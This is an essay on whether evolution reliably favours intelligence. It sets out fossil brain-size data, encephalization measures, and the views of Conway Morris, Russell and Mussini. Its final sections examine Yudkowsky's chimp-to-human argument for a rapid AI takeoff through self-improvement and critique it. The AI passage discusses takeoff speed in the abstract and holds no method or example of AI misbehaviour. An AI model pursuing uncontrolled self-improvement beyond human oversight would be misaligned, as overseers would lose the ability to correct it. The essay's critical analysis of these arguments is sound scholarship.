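# Does evolution reliably favour greater intelligence? The chimp-to-human argument and the anthropic alternative

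## What happened in human evolution and how a trend is recognised

Humans and chimpanzees descend from the same apes, which lived in Africa around six million years ago. On the human side, the brain has since grown to more than three times its original size, and humans have built cities and computers. Six million years is short compared with the history of life, which goes back more than three and a half billion years. Biologists and philosophers agree on the main dates and measurements but disagree about what the speed means. Some think greater intelligence is generally useful and evolves readily once selection acts on it. The chimp-to-human argument extends this view to artificial intelligence, which may also improve fast. Others attribute the outcome to conditions peculiar to one lineage, or point out that only creatures whose ancestors became intelligent are around to ask the question.

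### The timeline

In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) sequenced the genomes of six ape species almost completely. Using the regions that align reliably between species, they estimated that humans and chimpanzees split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. The 2021 review *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists earlier estimates ranging from about 5 million to 10.6 million years ago.

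Hominins are the species on the human side of the split. Palaeontologists estimate a hominin's brain size from the volume of its braincase, which they measure using a cast of the inside of the skull or a scan. In primates, one millilitre of braincase volume corresponds to almost exactly one gram of brain. The averages below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023).

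| Species | Lived (years ago) | Mean brain volume | Skulls measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzee, for comparison | living | 405 ml | |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 million | 300–350 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | just over 2 million to about 1.5 million | 609 ml | 6 |
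| *Homo ergaster* (Africa) | just under 2 million to 1.5 million | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 (perhaps earlier) to 40,000 | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | roughly 50,000–12,000 | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | living | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

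The oldest entry, *Sahelanthropus*, is dated to seven million years ago, which would place it before the genetic date for the split. Either the split is somewhat older than Yoo and colleagues estimate, or the skull belongs to an ape from outside the human line. This matters little here, because brain size hardly changed for more than half of the period. The earliest hominins had slightly smaller brains than living chimpanzees, *A. afarensis* exceeded the chimpanzee average by only a tenth, and a related species still had just 450 ml 2.5 million years ago. Nearly all the growth came after that, so an argument from the speed of the change should probably measure it from that date.

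Some lineages did not follow the trend toward larger brains. *Homo naledi*, a South African species, lived around 300,000 years ago and had a brain of 465 to 610 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 426 ml some 100,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues would remove both species from the genus *Homo*. In our own species, average brain size has fallen by 169 ml, or about 11 percent, since the late Ice Age.

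It is less clear how smoothly brains grew. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds two standstills, from 3.2 to 2.0 million and from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago, each followed by a period of directional increase. Tattersall and colleagues think most of the increases coincided with the arrival of new species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested that idea on 285 fossil skulls, repeating the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates, body masses and family trees. They found that brains grew within species, faster in the later ones, and that the number of branching events did not predict brain size. Their result looks stronger, since Tattersall and colleagues mostly compare species averages by eye. But it depends on assigning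 each skull to the right species, and Tattersall and colleagues doubt anyone can do that yet. Neither account describes a single, steady pressure toward larger brains acting on all hominins alike.

Stone tools came well before most of the brain growth. In *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, Key (2026) gives a date of about 3.3 million years ago for the oldest known tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, and estimates from the spacing of known sites that toolmaking began nearer 3.9 million years ago. Simple flakes struck from stone cores, known as the Oldowan industry, appear from about 2.9 million years ago, and Acheulean hand-axes from about 1.75 million. As many as 15 hominin species overlapped in time with the Oldowan, so archaeologists can seldom be sure which species made a given flake.

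*Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old. According to *Dentition of the Mugharet El'Aliya Fossil Human Maxilla, Morocco*, most researchers consider fossils of that age from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco the earliest in our lineage. Tattersall and colleagues exclude these fossils from the species and date its start to about 230,000 years ago, based on a skeleton from Ethiopia. The lineage goes back further, and *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* describes fossils from Casablanca, about 773,000 years old, that lie close to its root.

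### What "intelligence" can mean

Brain volume is only a proxy for intelligence, but it is useful because fossils preserve it. It is a fairly good guide within the primates. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) cites studies in which absolute brain size tracked problem-solving better than brain size relative to the body, though it also cites lemurs that did as well as larger-brained primates on many tasks. Brain volume is a poor guide across more distantly related groups, since an African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's.

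The encephalization quotient (EQ) corrects for body size. The psychologist Harry Jerison devised it on the reasoning that running a body of a given size takes a certain amount of brain, and that whatever exceeds this amount is free for other work. EQ is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected at its body mass. With the constants that McBride and Morton (2018), in *Indices of comparative cognition*, use, and both masses in grams,

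$$\text{EQ} = \frac{\text{brain mass}}{0.12 \times (\text{body mass})^{2/3}}$$

For a person with an assumed weight of 65 kg, raising 65,000 to the power two-thirds gives about 1,617, so the expected brain mass is 194 g. The modern average brain is 1,330 g, which gives an EQ of 1,330 / 194, or 6.9. A chimpanzee of 45 kg, a typical weight in the wild, has an expected brain mass of 152 g and an actual one of 405 g, so its EQ is 2.7. The human EQ is about 2.6 times the chimpanzee's, while the human brain is 3.3 times as heavy.

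These figures are less reliable than they look. The same person, with the same brain, would have an EQ of 6.0 at 80 kg and 7.7 at 55 kg. For fossils, body mass is itself an estimate. Using a different equation, Cofran and colleagues calculated an EQ of 3.7 to 4.5 for one *H. naledi* individual, depending on which joint they used to estimate its weight and how much error they allowed. *Why big brains?* notes that a lineage can also raise its EQ just by evolving a smaller body. EQ also misranks some living animals. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas but not greater cognitive ability.

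Neuron counts are a more direct measure of a brain's capacity to process information, provided they cover the relevant region. The elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a large role in movement. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports 5.6 billion neurons in the elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and planning, and an estimated 8 billion in the chimpanzee's. The human cortex has about 16 billion. McBride and Morton compared several measures with performance on a task in which an animal learns which of two images earns food, then has to unlearn it when the experimenters swap the reward. The number of cortical neurons accounted for 66 percent of the variation between species, EQ for 42 percent and brain volume for 30 percent. However, this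 was only one task, and sheep came third in a field that included primates and dogs, which is a reason to doubt that it tests general intelligence. Long-finned pilot whales also complicate the use of cortical neuron counts, since they have more neurons than humans in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex.

Behaviour would be the most direct evidence, but a test that suits one species may be unfair to another, and nobody can test an extinct one. Extinct hominins left behind technology, which is a poor guide to the individual mind. Oldowan tools changed very little in over a million years, and orangutans can make similar ones spontaneously if given the right materials, according to *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*. *H. floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's. Technology also accumulates, so people went from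 stone blades to spacecraft in the last ten thousand years while their brains, if anything, got smaller. For the argument about evolution and AI, human-level intelligence therefore means the ability, individual and collective, to build a technological civilization and ask about one's own origin.

### Four claims in one phrase

The statement that evolution favours intelligence can stand for any of four claims:

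- Selection favours intelligence in most lineages.
- The maximum intelligence on Earth rises over time.
- Human-level intelligence is likely to evolve on a planet like ours.
- Further gains come easily once a lineage is on the path.

People often treat these claims as interchangeable, but each can be true while another is false. Suppose that on some planet brain size drifts at random, up in some lineages and down in others. The largest brain on the planet will tend to get larger over time, even though selection doesn't favour intelligence anywhere. Or suppose selection does favour intelligence in most lineages, but brain tissue needs so much energy that they all stop at about the level of a crow. Then a civilization never appears.

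Whether human-level intelligence is likely is also a separate question from whether gains in intelligence come easily. Perhaps only one lineage in a billion develops the right hands, diet and social life, and its brain then triples in size in two million years. Gains come easily to that lineage, but most planets of this kind will have no such lineage. Conversely, gains might be very slow, say five percent every hundred million years, and human-level intelligence could still be likely, because that rate compounds to a sevenfold increase over four billion years.

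The hominin record provides direct evidence only about how easily further gains in intelligence come, and even on that question it covers just one small group of related species. Testing the other three claims requires evidence from lineages that did not lead to humans.

### Trends, luck and who is there to look

In a driven trend, something pushes most lineages to change in the same direction. For example, most of a continent's mammals might evolve thicker fur because the climate cools. In a passive trend, the maximum value of a trait rises because lineages start near a lower limit and change at random. The first animals were tiny, and an animal can shrink only so far, so random change alone would eventually have produced some big ones.

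A small calculation shows how easy it is to take one kind of trend for the other. Start 1,000 lineages at brain size 1, the smallest possible. In each period every lineage moves up or down by one, except that a lineage at size 1 stays put when it would have gone down. After three periods the expected numbers are these:

| Brain size | Lineages, if up and down are equally likely | Lineages, if up has a 3 in 4 chance |
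| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 375 | 109 |
| 2 | 375 | 328 |
| 3 | 125 | 141 |
| 4 | 125 | 422 |

The largest brain is 4 in both cases, and the average also rises in both, from 1 to 2.0 without a push and to 2.9 with one. A rise in the largest or average brain size therefore does not establish that selection favoured bigger brains. The difference shows at the low end, where three-quarters of the undriven lineages still have a brain of size 1 or 2. Tests for a driven trend therefore check whether the smallest brains are growing too, and whether descendants usually have bigger brains than their ancestors in lineages well above the lower limit.

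Convergence is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages, as with the wings of birds and bats. It is some evidence that a trait is both useful and feasible to evolve. Tattersall and colleagues count at least three lineages of *Homo*, in Asia, Europe and Africa, whose brains grew larger independently. However, these lineages were closely related and already had free hands and stone tools, so their convergence is evidence about what happens to lineages with those traits, but hardly any evidence about how lineages acquire them.

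Contingency means that an outcome depends on particular earlier events that could easily have gone differently. If the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago had missed, the large dinosaurs might have survived and apes might never have evolved.

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only some histories produce observers. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, illustrates this with bombers in the Second World War. Engineers counted bullet holes on returning aircraft to decide where to add armour, and the statistician Abraham Wald advised them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Evidence from human evolution is subject to the same bias. If intelligence requires a long series of unlikely accidents, every intelligent species will find all of those accidents in its own past, however many planets never produced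 intelligent life. Sandberg therefore argues that our existence alone does not show whether intelligence is common. Whether we can infer anything more from it depends on disputed rules for reasoning about one's own existence, chiefly the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption.

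## The view that evolution tends toward greater intelligence

The claim that evolution tends toward greater intelligence has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, something pushes most lineages toward greater intelligence. In the weak version, lineages change in all directions without any general push, but given enough lineages and enough time, one will reach human-level intelligence.

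Frank Drake, a radio astronomer who pioneered the search for signals from other civilizations, held the strong version of this view, that intelligence should appear wherever life has a suitable start and enough time. Drake (1981), in *Space Travel and Life Beyond the Earth*, compared evolution to a cork on the sea, which bobs to and fro but drifts with the current in the long run. His evidence was a curve from the Canadian palaeontologist Dale Russell, which Drake thought rose remarkably steadily. Russell and Séguin (1982), in *Reconstructions of the Small Cretaceous Theropod Stenonychosaurus inequalis and a Hypothetical Dinosauroid*, describe the curve as passing through the highest relative brain size known at each point in the last 600 million years.

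The astronomer Carl Sagan defended something closer to the weak version in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, estimated that as many as 50 billion species have existed on Earth and pointed out that only one founded a civilization. Sagan answered that there may be many routes to a creature that can build a radio telescope, each unlikely, and that their chances add up.

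Mayr's count is a serious problem for the strong version, since the bacteria, fungi and plants among those species show no movement toward intelligence. It is a much less serious problem for the weak version. If every species had an independent one in 50 billion chance, at least one would succeed about 63 percent of the time, and nearly all the others would fail, as Mayr describes. However, the count doesn't show that the chance is that high. Even if it were a million times lower, anyone able to do the count would still find one success.

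### Why intelligence might pay

Brain tissue uses about 20 times as much energy as the same mass of muscle, according to Skeptic's *The Asteroid That Made a Mouse Into a Man*, a popular article from 2025. A larger brain therefore spreads only if its benefits make up for the extra energy it uses, and biologists have proposed several ways it could provide such benefits.

One mechanism that could favour greater intelligence is an arms race between predators and prey. Suppose some foxes are slightly better than others at guessing which way a rabbit will turn. They catch more rabbits and raise more cubs, so the ability spreads. More of the surviving rabbits are then ones that are hard to predict or that remember where foxes hunt. As their offspring become more common, the foxes' catch falls back to its original level, and any further improvement in guessing is again an advantage. Both species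 become more intelligent, although the foxes end up no better fed and the rabbits no safer.

Some evidence supports this. Russell and Séguin cite research in which carnivorous mammals and the herbivores they hunt had similar ranges of relative brain size, as one would expect if the two had evolved larger brains in response to each other. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, reviews a marine case. The ancestors of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish had shells, and several of their lineages reduced or lost them while fish were diversifying. An animal without a shell has to hide, flee or outwit its predators, which may be how these molluscs came to have the most complex nervous systems of any invertebrates. But an arms race need not favour intelligence, because prey can also respond with armour, speed, poison or more offspring, and most prey species have done something of that kind.

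Rivalry within a species is harder to escape. If individuals win food or mates by anticipating what others will do, the better anticipators leave more offspring, and the next generation faces cleverer rivals. As Skeptic points out, success in this race means getting ahead of others, so an improvement everyone shares doesn't end it. The race stops only when the burden of extra brain tissue outweighs the benefit of the extra food or mates. Social rivalry is probably not essential for intelligence to evolve, though. Mussini notes that of all the factors researchers have proposed to explain intelligence in mammals and birds, only a complex and variable habitat also applies to octopuses and their relatives.

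That factor matters because inherited behaviour changes slowly. When a plant fails, a bird with a fixed taste for its seeds starves, while one that experiments may find something else to eat. The pressure can reverse when life becomes predictable, which Skeptic suggests is a reason about half of domesticated species have smaller brains than their wild ancestors. But complex, changeable habitats are at least as old as the first large animals, so they cannot by themselves explain why the cleverest animals all appeared so late.

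The delay might have occurred because later innovations depend on earlier ones. Conway Morris (2022), in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, calls evolution lazy, meaning that it reuses parts that arose for other purposes. Many of the steps toward a nervous system happened in single-celled organisms, which had no use for a brain, and proteins in the eye's lens first served other functions in microbes. Mussini reports the hypothesis that flowering plants made land ecosystems more productive and so helped to feed animals whose brains need a lot of energy. Such innovations make the next step possible for more lineages but do not push any of them toward intelligence, so they support the weak version more than the strong one.

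### Conway Morris and the inevitable humanoid

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, has made the most ambitious case that something like a human was bound to evolve. He argues mainly from convergence. In *Life*, Conway Morris (2003) counts at least seven independent origins of the camera eye, which humans and octopuses both have, and at least four of the compound eye, which flies have. The number of organisms possible in principle is astronomical, but he thinks nearly all of them would not work, so evolution keeps arriving at the few designs that do.

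He then applies this to humans. He lists the main properties of a humanoid as warm blood, sophisticated vocalisation, walking on two legs, cultural transmission, toolmaking and intelligence. Each has evolved more than once, so in his view a creature that combines them is as inevitable as any other case of convergence. He thinks that if our ancestors had not evolved this combination, another group would have done so fairly soon.

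Conway Morris has two replies to the objection that an accident could have broken the chain. The first is that substitutes can evolve for missing parts. Most animals detect smells using one family of proteins, but insects use a protein that evolved separately and has almost the same structure, so losing one component need not block a whole line of development.

His second reply concerns mass extinctions, which the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought had repeatedly sent life in unpredictable directions. Conway Morris argues that if the asteroid had missed 66 million years ago, a cooling climate would still have given warm-blooded mammals and birds the advantage outside the tropics, and clever, dexterous primates or something like them would eventually have displaced the dinosaurs. In 2003 he wrote that mass extinctions can only postpone such outcomes, but by 2022 he believed that each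 one brings them forward by about 50 million years. He reversed the direction of the effect but kept his conclusion, which suggests that it doesn't rest on much evidence about extinctions. His asteroid scenario also assumes that dinosaurs would have coped badly with cold.

Critics have mainly questioned whether human intelligence is convergent. Why Evolution Is True's *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011) compares human intelligence to feathers and the elephant's trunk, which evolved only once, and attributes Conway Morris's conclusion to his religion. Conway Morris openly looks for agreement between the history of life and Christianity, but his motive doesn't determine whether his argument is sound.

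The biological objection is harder to answer, partly because Conway Morris also holds that the mental gulf between humans and other animals is real and that research has made it look deeper. If he is right, dolphins and crows have converged on something well short of human intelligence. The list of humanoid properties has the same problem. New Caledonian crows have all six to some degree, yet crows have not built anything like a civilization. Either the list leaves out whatever made the difference, or crows need more time. Conway Morris acknowledges the gulf as a paradox, along with the absence of any sign of the extraterrestrial civilizations his argument leads him to expect.

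### Russell's dinosauroid

Russell explored a similar idea with a model. He and the taxidermist Ron Séguin first reconstructed *Stenonychosaurus*, a small carnivore from Alberta that lived 76 million years ago. It belonged to the troodontids, a group of birdlike dinosaurs with unusually large brains for their time. Russell and Séguin estimated that it weighed around 40 kg and had a brain of 37 to 45 g, which gives it an EQ of 0.24 to 0.34, roughly that of an armadillo or an opossum. It walked on two legs and had large eyes with overlapping fields of view. They thought one of its three fingers might have closed against the others like a thumb.

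They then imagined that the dinosaurs had survived and that this animal's descendants had reached a human EQ by today. They enlarged the braincase to 1,100 ml, matching the skull of a small woman in their museum's collection, and worked out what else would have to change. A heavy head is easier to balance on a vertical neck than to hold out on a horizontal one. An upright trunk also makes it easier to throw things and use tools. With the body upright, they shrank the tail to a stub, made the feet flat and copied the leg proportions from humans. The resulting "dinosauroid" stood 1.35 m tall, weighed 28.5 kg and had an EQ of 7.1.

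Russell and Séguin assumed intelligence from the start and tried to derive the body that would go with it, so the exercise was not a prediction that dinosaurs would have become intelligent, though it is sometimes taken as one. They conceded that the body's resemblance to humans might reflect bias, and they asked colleagues to propose alternatives. Naish and Tattersdill (2021), in *Art, Anatomy, and the Stars*, went through Russell's letters and found that he was sympathetic to the idea that evolution has a direction. In one letter he suggested that the human form might be "a target that is easy for natural selection to hit". Naish and Tattersdill think troodontids were more like turkeys or hornbills than like early humans. Later fossils have also ruled out the thumb-like finger.

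The growth in brain size is an even bigger assumption than the body shape. Mussini reproduces a line that Russell fitted in 1983 to the highest EQ known at each time, where *t* is the number of millions of years before the present:

$$\ln \text{EQ} = 0.0135 \times (531 - t) - 6.23$$

On this line, the maximum EQ doubles about every 51 million years (ln 2 / 0.0135 = 51) and reaches 2.6 today, about the EQ of a chimpanzee. A troodontid lineage that started at 0.34 and grew at the same rate for 76 million years would have increased by a factor of 2.8, to about 0.95 today. It would need about 225 million years to reach 7.1. To match humans by now, its descendants would have had to repeat the much steeper rise that occurred at the very end, in humans and their recent ancestors.

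Birds are the one group of dinosaurs that survived, and their history is a better guide than the dinosauroid model. According to Mussini, troodontids had EQs comparable to those of ostriches and chickens, with no sustained upward trend. Birds took tens of millions of years more to produce crows and parrots. Intelligence did increase in a few lineages, but by far less than Russell and Séguin assumed. When Naish and Tattersdill had the dinosauroid's EQ recalculated with a formula based on birds, the result was 22, compared with 3 for a macaw and 17 for a human.

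### A curve that ends with ourselves

One objection to extrapolating any such curve is that other traits would give similar curves. Plotting the longest nose known from each geological period would produce a line that rises to the elephant's trunk, yet nobody would infer that evolution tends toward trunks. Humans picked relative brain size because it is the trait in which we are extreme. The curve was also bound to end high, because only a species near the top of it could have drawn it. The later part of Russell's data also consists largely of early primates and members of the genus *Homo*, so it mostly shows what happened in and around one lineage.

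The best reply is to set aside our own lineage and look at the others. Only one lineage has to become intelligent for observers to exist. Our existence doesn't require clever crows, dolphins or octopuses, so evidence from them is much less subject to the selection effect. Relative brain size did rise in several of these groups, and over the last ten million years it rose faster in some dolphins than in hominins, as Mussini reports.

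This isn't quite enough, because it singles out groups that are clever today, and the winners of any random process will have ancestors that look less impressive. Mussini also searched the fossil record for extinct groups that might have been on the way to intelligence, and found no convincing candidates outside the direct relatives of today's clever animals. The most advanced of the early relatives of mammals, a burrower from about 255 million years ago, had an EQ of 0.52, and flying reptiles scored below every living bird. So the late arrival of complex intelligence looks like a real feature of the record. It could still be a passive trend, and Mussini largely explains it as one.

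### Mussini's argument from recency

Giovanni Mussini, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, examines the inference that technological civilization was a fluke because it arose only once. Such a civilization depends on cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on techniques it learned from the last. Cumulative culture requires general intelligence, social life, tool use and behaviour learned from others. Mussini counts at least eight groups in which this combination evolved: apes, Old World monkeys, New World monkeys, whales and dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots, and octopuses with their relatives. He argues that all eight acquired it within about the last 100 million years, after more than 500 million years of animal evolution.

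Octopuses are the important test of this view. Their ancestors separated from ours nearly 600 million years ago, and some writers have assumed that their intelligence is almost as old. If so, an intelligent lineage has existed for half a billion years without producing a civilization. Mussini replies that the early relatives of modern octopuses and cuttlefish had much simpler brains. In that case, no group has had these abilities for very long. The first technological species on any planet will find no others before it, so early in the process we would expect to be alone, even if more such species will evolve later.

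To explain the clustering, he combines a passive trend in intelligence with exponential growth in the number of lineages. As a simplified example, suppose each lineage has the same small chance of becoming clever in every 100-million-year period, and the number of lineages doubles each period. Over five periods, the expected numbers of newly clever lineages are in the ratio 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Just over half are expected to appear in the last period, compared with a fifth if the number of lineages had stayed constant. A sixth period would be expected to produce more than the first five combined.

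Mussini thinks this fits the evidence better than the idea that intelligence could evolve only once the environment was right, such as when the climate cooled, since parrots, primates and the ancestors of elephants all evolved larger brains in warm regions. His view is a version of the weak claim because it doesn't require general selection for intelligence. He concludes that humans are probably the first technological species on Earth but unlikely to be the last.

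The forecast depends on the assumptions that complex life has another 800 to 1,200 million years and that diversity will keep growing without limit. Other palaeontologists think that diversity levels off, and that its apparent acceleration partly reflects how unevenly the fossil record samples the past. Mussini relies on recent simulations that favour exponential growth, but if those are wrong, both his explanation of the past and his forecast are much weaker. He also sets aside competition between intelligent species, although a species that has already spread over the whole planet could easily prevent a second one from arising.

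The most doubtful assumption is that the last step is easy. Only one of the eight groups developed open-ended cumulative culture, and it did so in under ten million years. Mussini takes that speed as a guide to what crows, dolphins or monkeys might do. But the selection effect does apply to this part of the record, because observers always belong to a lineage that made the step.

Mussini answers that a selection effect may explain why humans appeared late in the Earth's habitable lifetime, but not why we appeared so soon after other clever animals, within about 100 million years out of a possible 1,300 million. This counts against the last step being a fluke but doesn't rule it out. If the step were a single, extremely unlikely event that happened somewhere in that window, it would be equally likely to happen at any point, so the chance of it happening in the first 100 million years would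 be about 8 percent. Parrots are evidence in favour of a fluke. By Mussini's own dating, their abilities probably go back to an ancestor that lived 30 to 40 million years ago. That is several times as long as hominins needed to get from an ape's abilities to ours, and no parrot has made the same step.

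## The chimp-to-human argument

Mussini uses the speed of the last step, from an ape's abilities to ours, as a guide to what other clever animals might do. Defenders of the chimp-to-human argument use the same speed to predict how quickly AI could improve. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

Yudkowsky claims that a moderate amount of further work on a mind's design yields a large gain in what it can do. This is separate from whether selection favours intelligence in most species. He allows that evolution might produce even mouse-level intelligence on only a tiny fraction of planets. His argument concerns how hard it is to improve a brain that is already as good as an ape's, and whether the answer carries over to machines.

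### Origins in a debate about AI

The argument took shape in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether an AI could rapidly improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for a very fast takeoff.

Hanson opened with Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help them build better tools. The team was far ahead of everyone else, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse. Yet it never pulled away from the rest of the economy, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community, and asked why a small AI project should be different. Yudkowsky thought the main difference was how directly each improvement helps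 make the next one, and that this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched all of evolution and now see the first talking hominins. The sceptic expects brains to run into diminishing returns. The believer asks why, then, they have kept getting larger. The sceptic attributes this to sexual selection, then objects that chimpanzees share nearly all of the hominins' evolutionary history, so they should be able to do about 95 percent as well. The believer can only guess at why they don't, suggesting, for example, that learning compounds during childhood or that there is a threshold in the nature of thought.

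Nine days later, Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) explored the threshold idea, comparing general intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. He thought the contrast between humans and chimpanzees was only weak evidence for this, since a few million years is also long enough for a series of improvements. His later version of the argument relies mostly on such a series. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, still suggests that a single missing piece might set one AI apart, as something once set humans apart from other animals. But it adds that the book's case doesn't depend on thresholds.

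### The premises

The fullest version comes from Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He presents it informally and admits that much of it is hard to quantify. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Humans are much more capable than the apes they descend from, and better brains account for a good part of the difference.
2. Natural selection produced those brains. It has no foresight, and the way it works did not fundamentally change during the evolution of mammals.
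3. Improvements did not become sharply harder to find, or sharply less valuable, as hominin brains got better.
4. Human engineers can improve minds more easily than natural selection can, and they will meet no special barrier near the human level.
5. An AI can use its gains in intelligence to improve its own design.

He concludes from these that an AI with roughly human ability, or perhaps much less, could far surpass us in a short time.

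Critics of the opening premise argue that our advantage comes largely from culture, which may be a gain a lineage can make only once. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that evolution had barely been selecting for the relevant skills in chimpanzees. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* continues the exchange in which Christiano's reply has been influential. The rest of the evolutionary case depends on the claim that improvements did not become sharply harder or less valuable. Yudkowsky supports this claim with the growth of the brain, the absence of close rivals and the mathematics of selection.

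### Why brains grew instead of shrinking

Energy that an animal uses for its brain is unavailable to its immune system or muscles. If an extra calorie led to more surviving offspring when used by the immune system than by the brain, selection would shift calories from the brain to the immune system until an extra calorie had the same benefit in either. A species that has stopped changing much should be close to that balance.

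Suppose a mutation improves the wiring of the human brain, or what Yudkowsky calls its algorithms, so that it can do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of about 20 percent. The lineage could then save energy by evolving a smaller brain. That should happen if more thinking has little value, as for a hunter who already outwits every deer, or if extra neurons do little to improve thinking. Hominin brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by Yudkowsky's figure. He infers that better thinking still led to more offspring, and that extra neurons still led to better thinking.

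Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it than before.

The fourfold figure is slightly high, since the ratio is 3.3 today and was about 3.7 in the late Ice Age, but this hardly affects the argument, which depends on the direction of the change. In a summary of the paper, Yudkowsky warns against treating brain growth as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the wiring. His reason is that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an australopith's brain had been enough to produce a human, it would probably have happened much sooner.

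A simple model clarifies what the growth rules out. Let *E* be the energy a brain uses, *a* the cognitive work it gets from each unit of energy, and *c* the number of offspring lost by diverting each unit from the rest of the body. Cognitive work is then *W* = *aE*, and selection pushes *E* toward the value that maximises the offspring gained from *W* minus the offspring lost, *cE*.

| Benefit of cognitive work | Best value of *E* | Brain's energy use if its efficiency doubles | Brain's energy use if energy costs half as much |
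| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2√*W* | *a*/*c*² | doubles | quadruples |
| ln *W* | 1/*c* | stays the same | doubles |
| A fixed task needing work *W*₀, with no benefit beyond it | *W*₀/*a* | halves | stays the same |

With the square-root benefit, doubling the cognitive work brings only 41 percent more benefit, yet the brain still grows when its wiring improves. Growth is therefore compatible with diminishing returns, as long as they are milder than logarithmic. This conclusion is weaker than "no diminishing returns", but it is still useful because people who predict that AI progress will stall often assume logarithmic returns, under which each equal step in ability needs several times as much computing power as the last.

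The last column of the table is more of a problem for Yudkowsky. Brains can also grow because energy has become easier to obtain, for instance because a lineage has found richer food. Even with logarithmic returns and no improvement in wiring, a brain would become four times as large if energy took a quarter as much effort to obtain. The equilibrium argument works only if better wiring caused most of the growth, and brain size alone can't show that.

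The recent past also fits the argument badly, because human brains have shrunk since the late Ice Age. Yudkowsky considers whether the birth canal stopped brains from growing further, but notes that some people with unusually large heads were born without killing their mothers. He thinks it plausible that the benefits of extra cognition, or of extra brain tissue, have levelled off. By his own test, then, returns may have started to diminish sharply at about the human level, which is where forecasts about AI depend most on returns holding up.

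Yudkowsky could answer that reproductive success is a poor guide to what a better mind can achieve. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of his examples of extreme intelligence, had only one child. This defence is reasonable, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's own argument. If smaller brains in recent millennia are little evidence about the returns on intelligence, then larger brains in earlier periods are also weaker evidence than he wants.

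### The missing runners-up

Yudkowsky also reasons that if each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, the leading species would slow down and others would catch up by making the easier improvements it had already made. Poison seems to have worked this way, since millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. He gives the example of language, where putting single words together with little or no grammar should be much easier to evolve than full grammar. Chimpanzees should therefore have had time to reach the simpler stage while hominins spent a long time evolving grammar, but they never did.

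This makes the isolation of humans evidence for high returns, but that isolation is awkward for Drake and Conway Morris, who expect intelligence to arise repeatedly.

But a species catches up only if selection is pushing it the same way. If language would have been of little use to chimpanzees, they wouldn't have it, however easy it was to evolve. Yudkowsky concedes that evolution doesn't always repeat itself, even in very similar species. Humans also had near rivals until recently, and some of today's gap between us and the next species exists because the species in between died out. But Neanderthals shared most of our evolutionary history, so their coming close is weak evidence of how hard the path is for other animals.

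A rough calculation makes the sceptic's 95 percent objection more exact. Animals have been evolving for more than 500 million years, and humans and chimpanzees had the same ancestors for all but the last six million or so, about 1 percent of that time. If selection on brains had been equally strong throughout, and ability had risen in proportion to total selection, humans would be only about 1 percent more capable than their common ancestor with chimpanzees. With diminishing returns, the lead would be even smaller. So if the gap is large, either improvements became easier to find as brains got better, or selection on brains became much stronger in the hominin line. Much of the dispute over the argument is about which of these happened.

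### How fast a useful mutation spreads

The formulas for the spread of a mutation put some limits on both possibilities. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) uses two standard ones. Suppose a new mutation appears in one member of a population of *N*, and carriers have on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as non-carriers. Then

$$\text{chance of spreading to everyone} \approx 2s, \qquad \text{generations needed} \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

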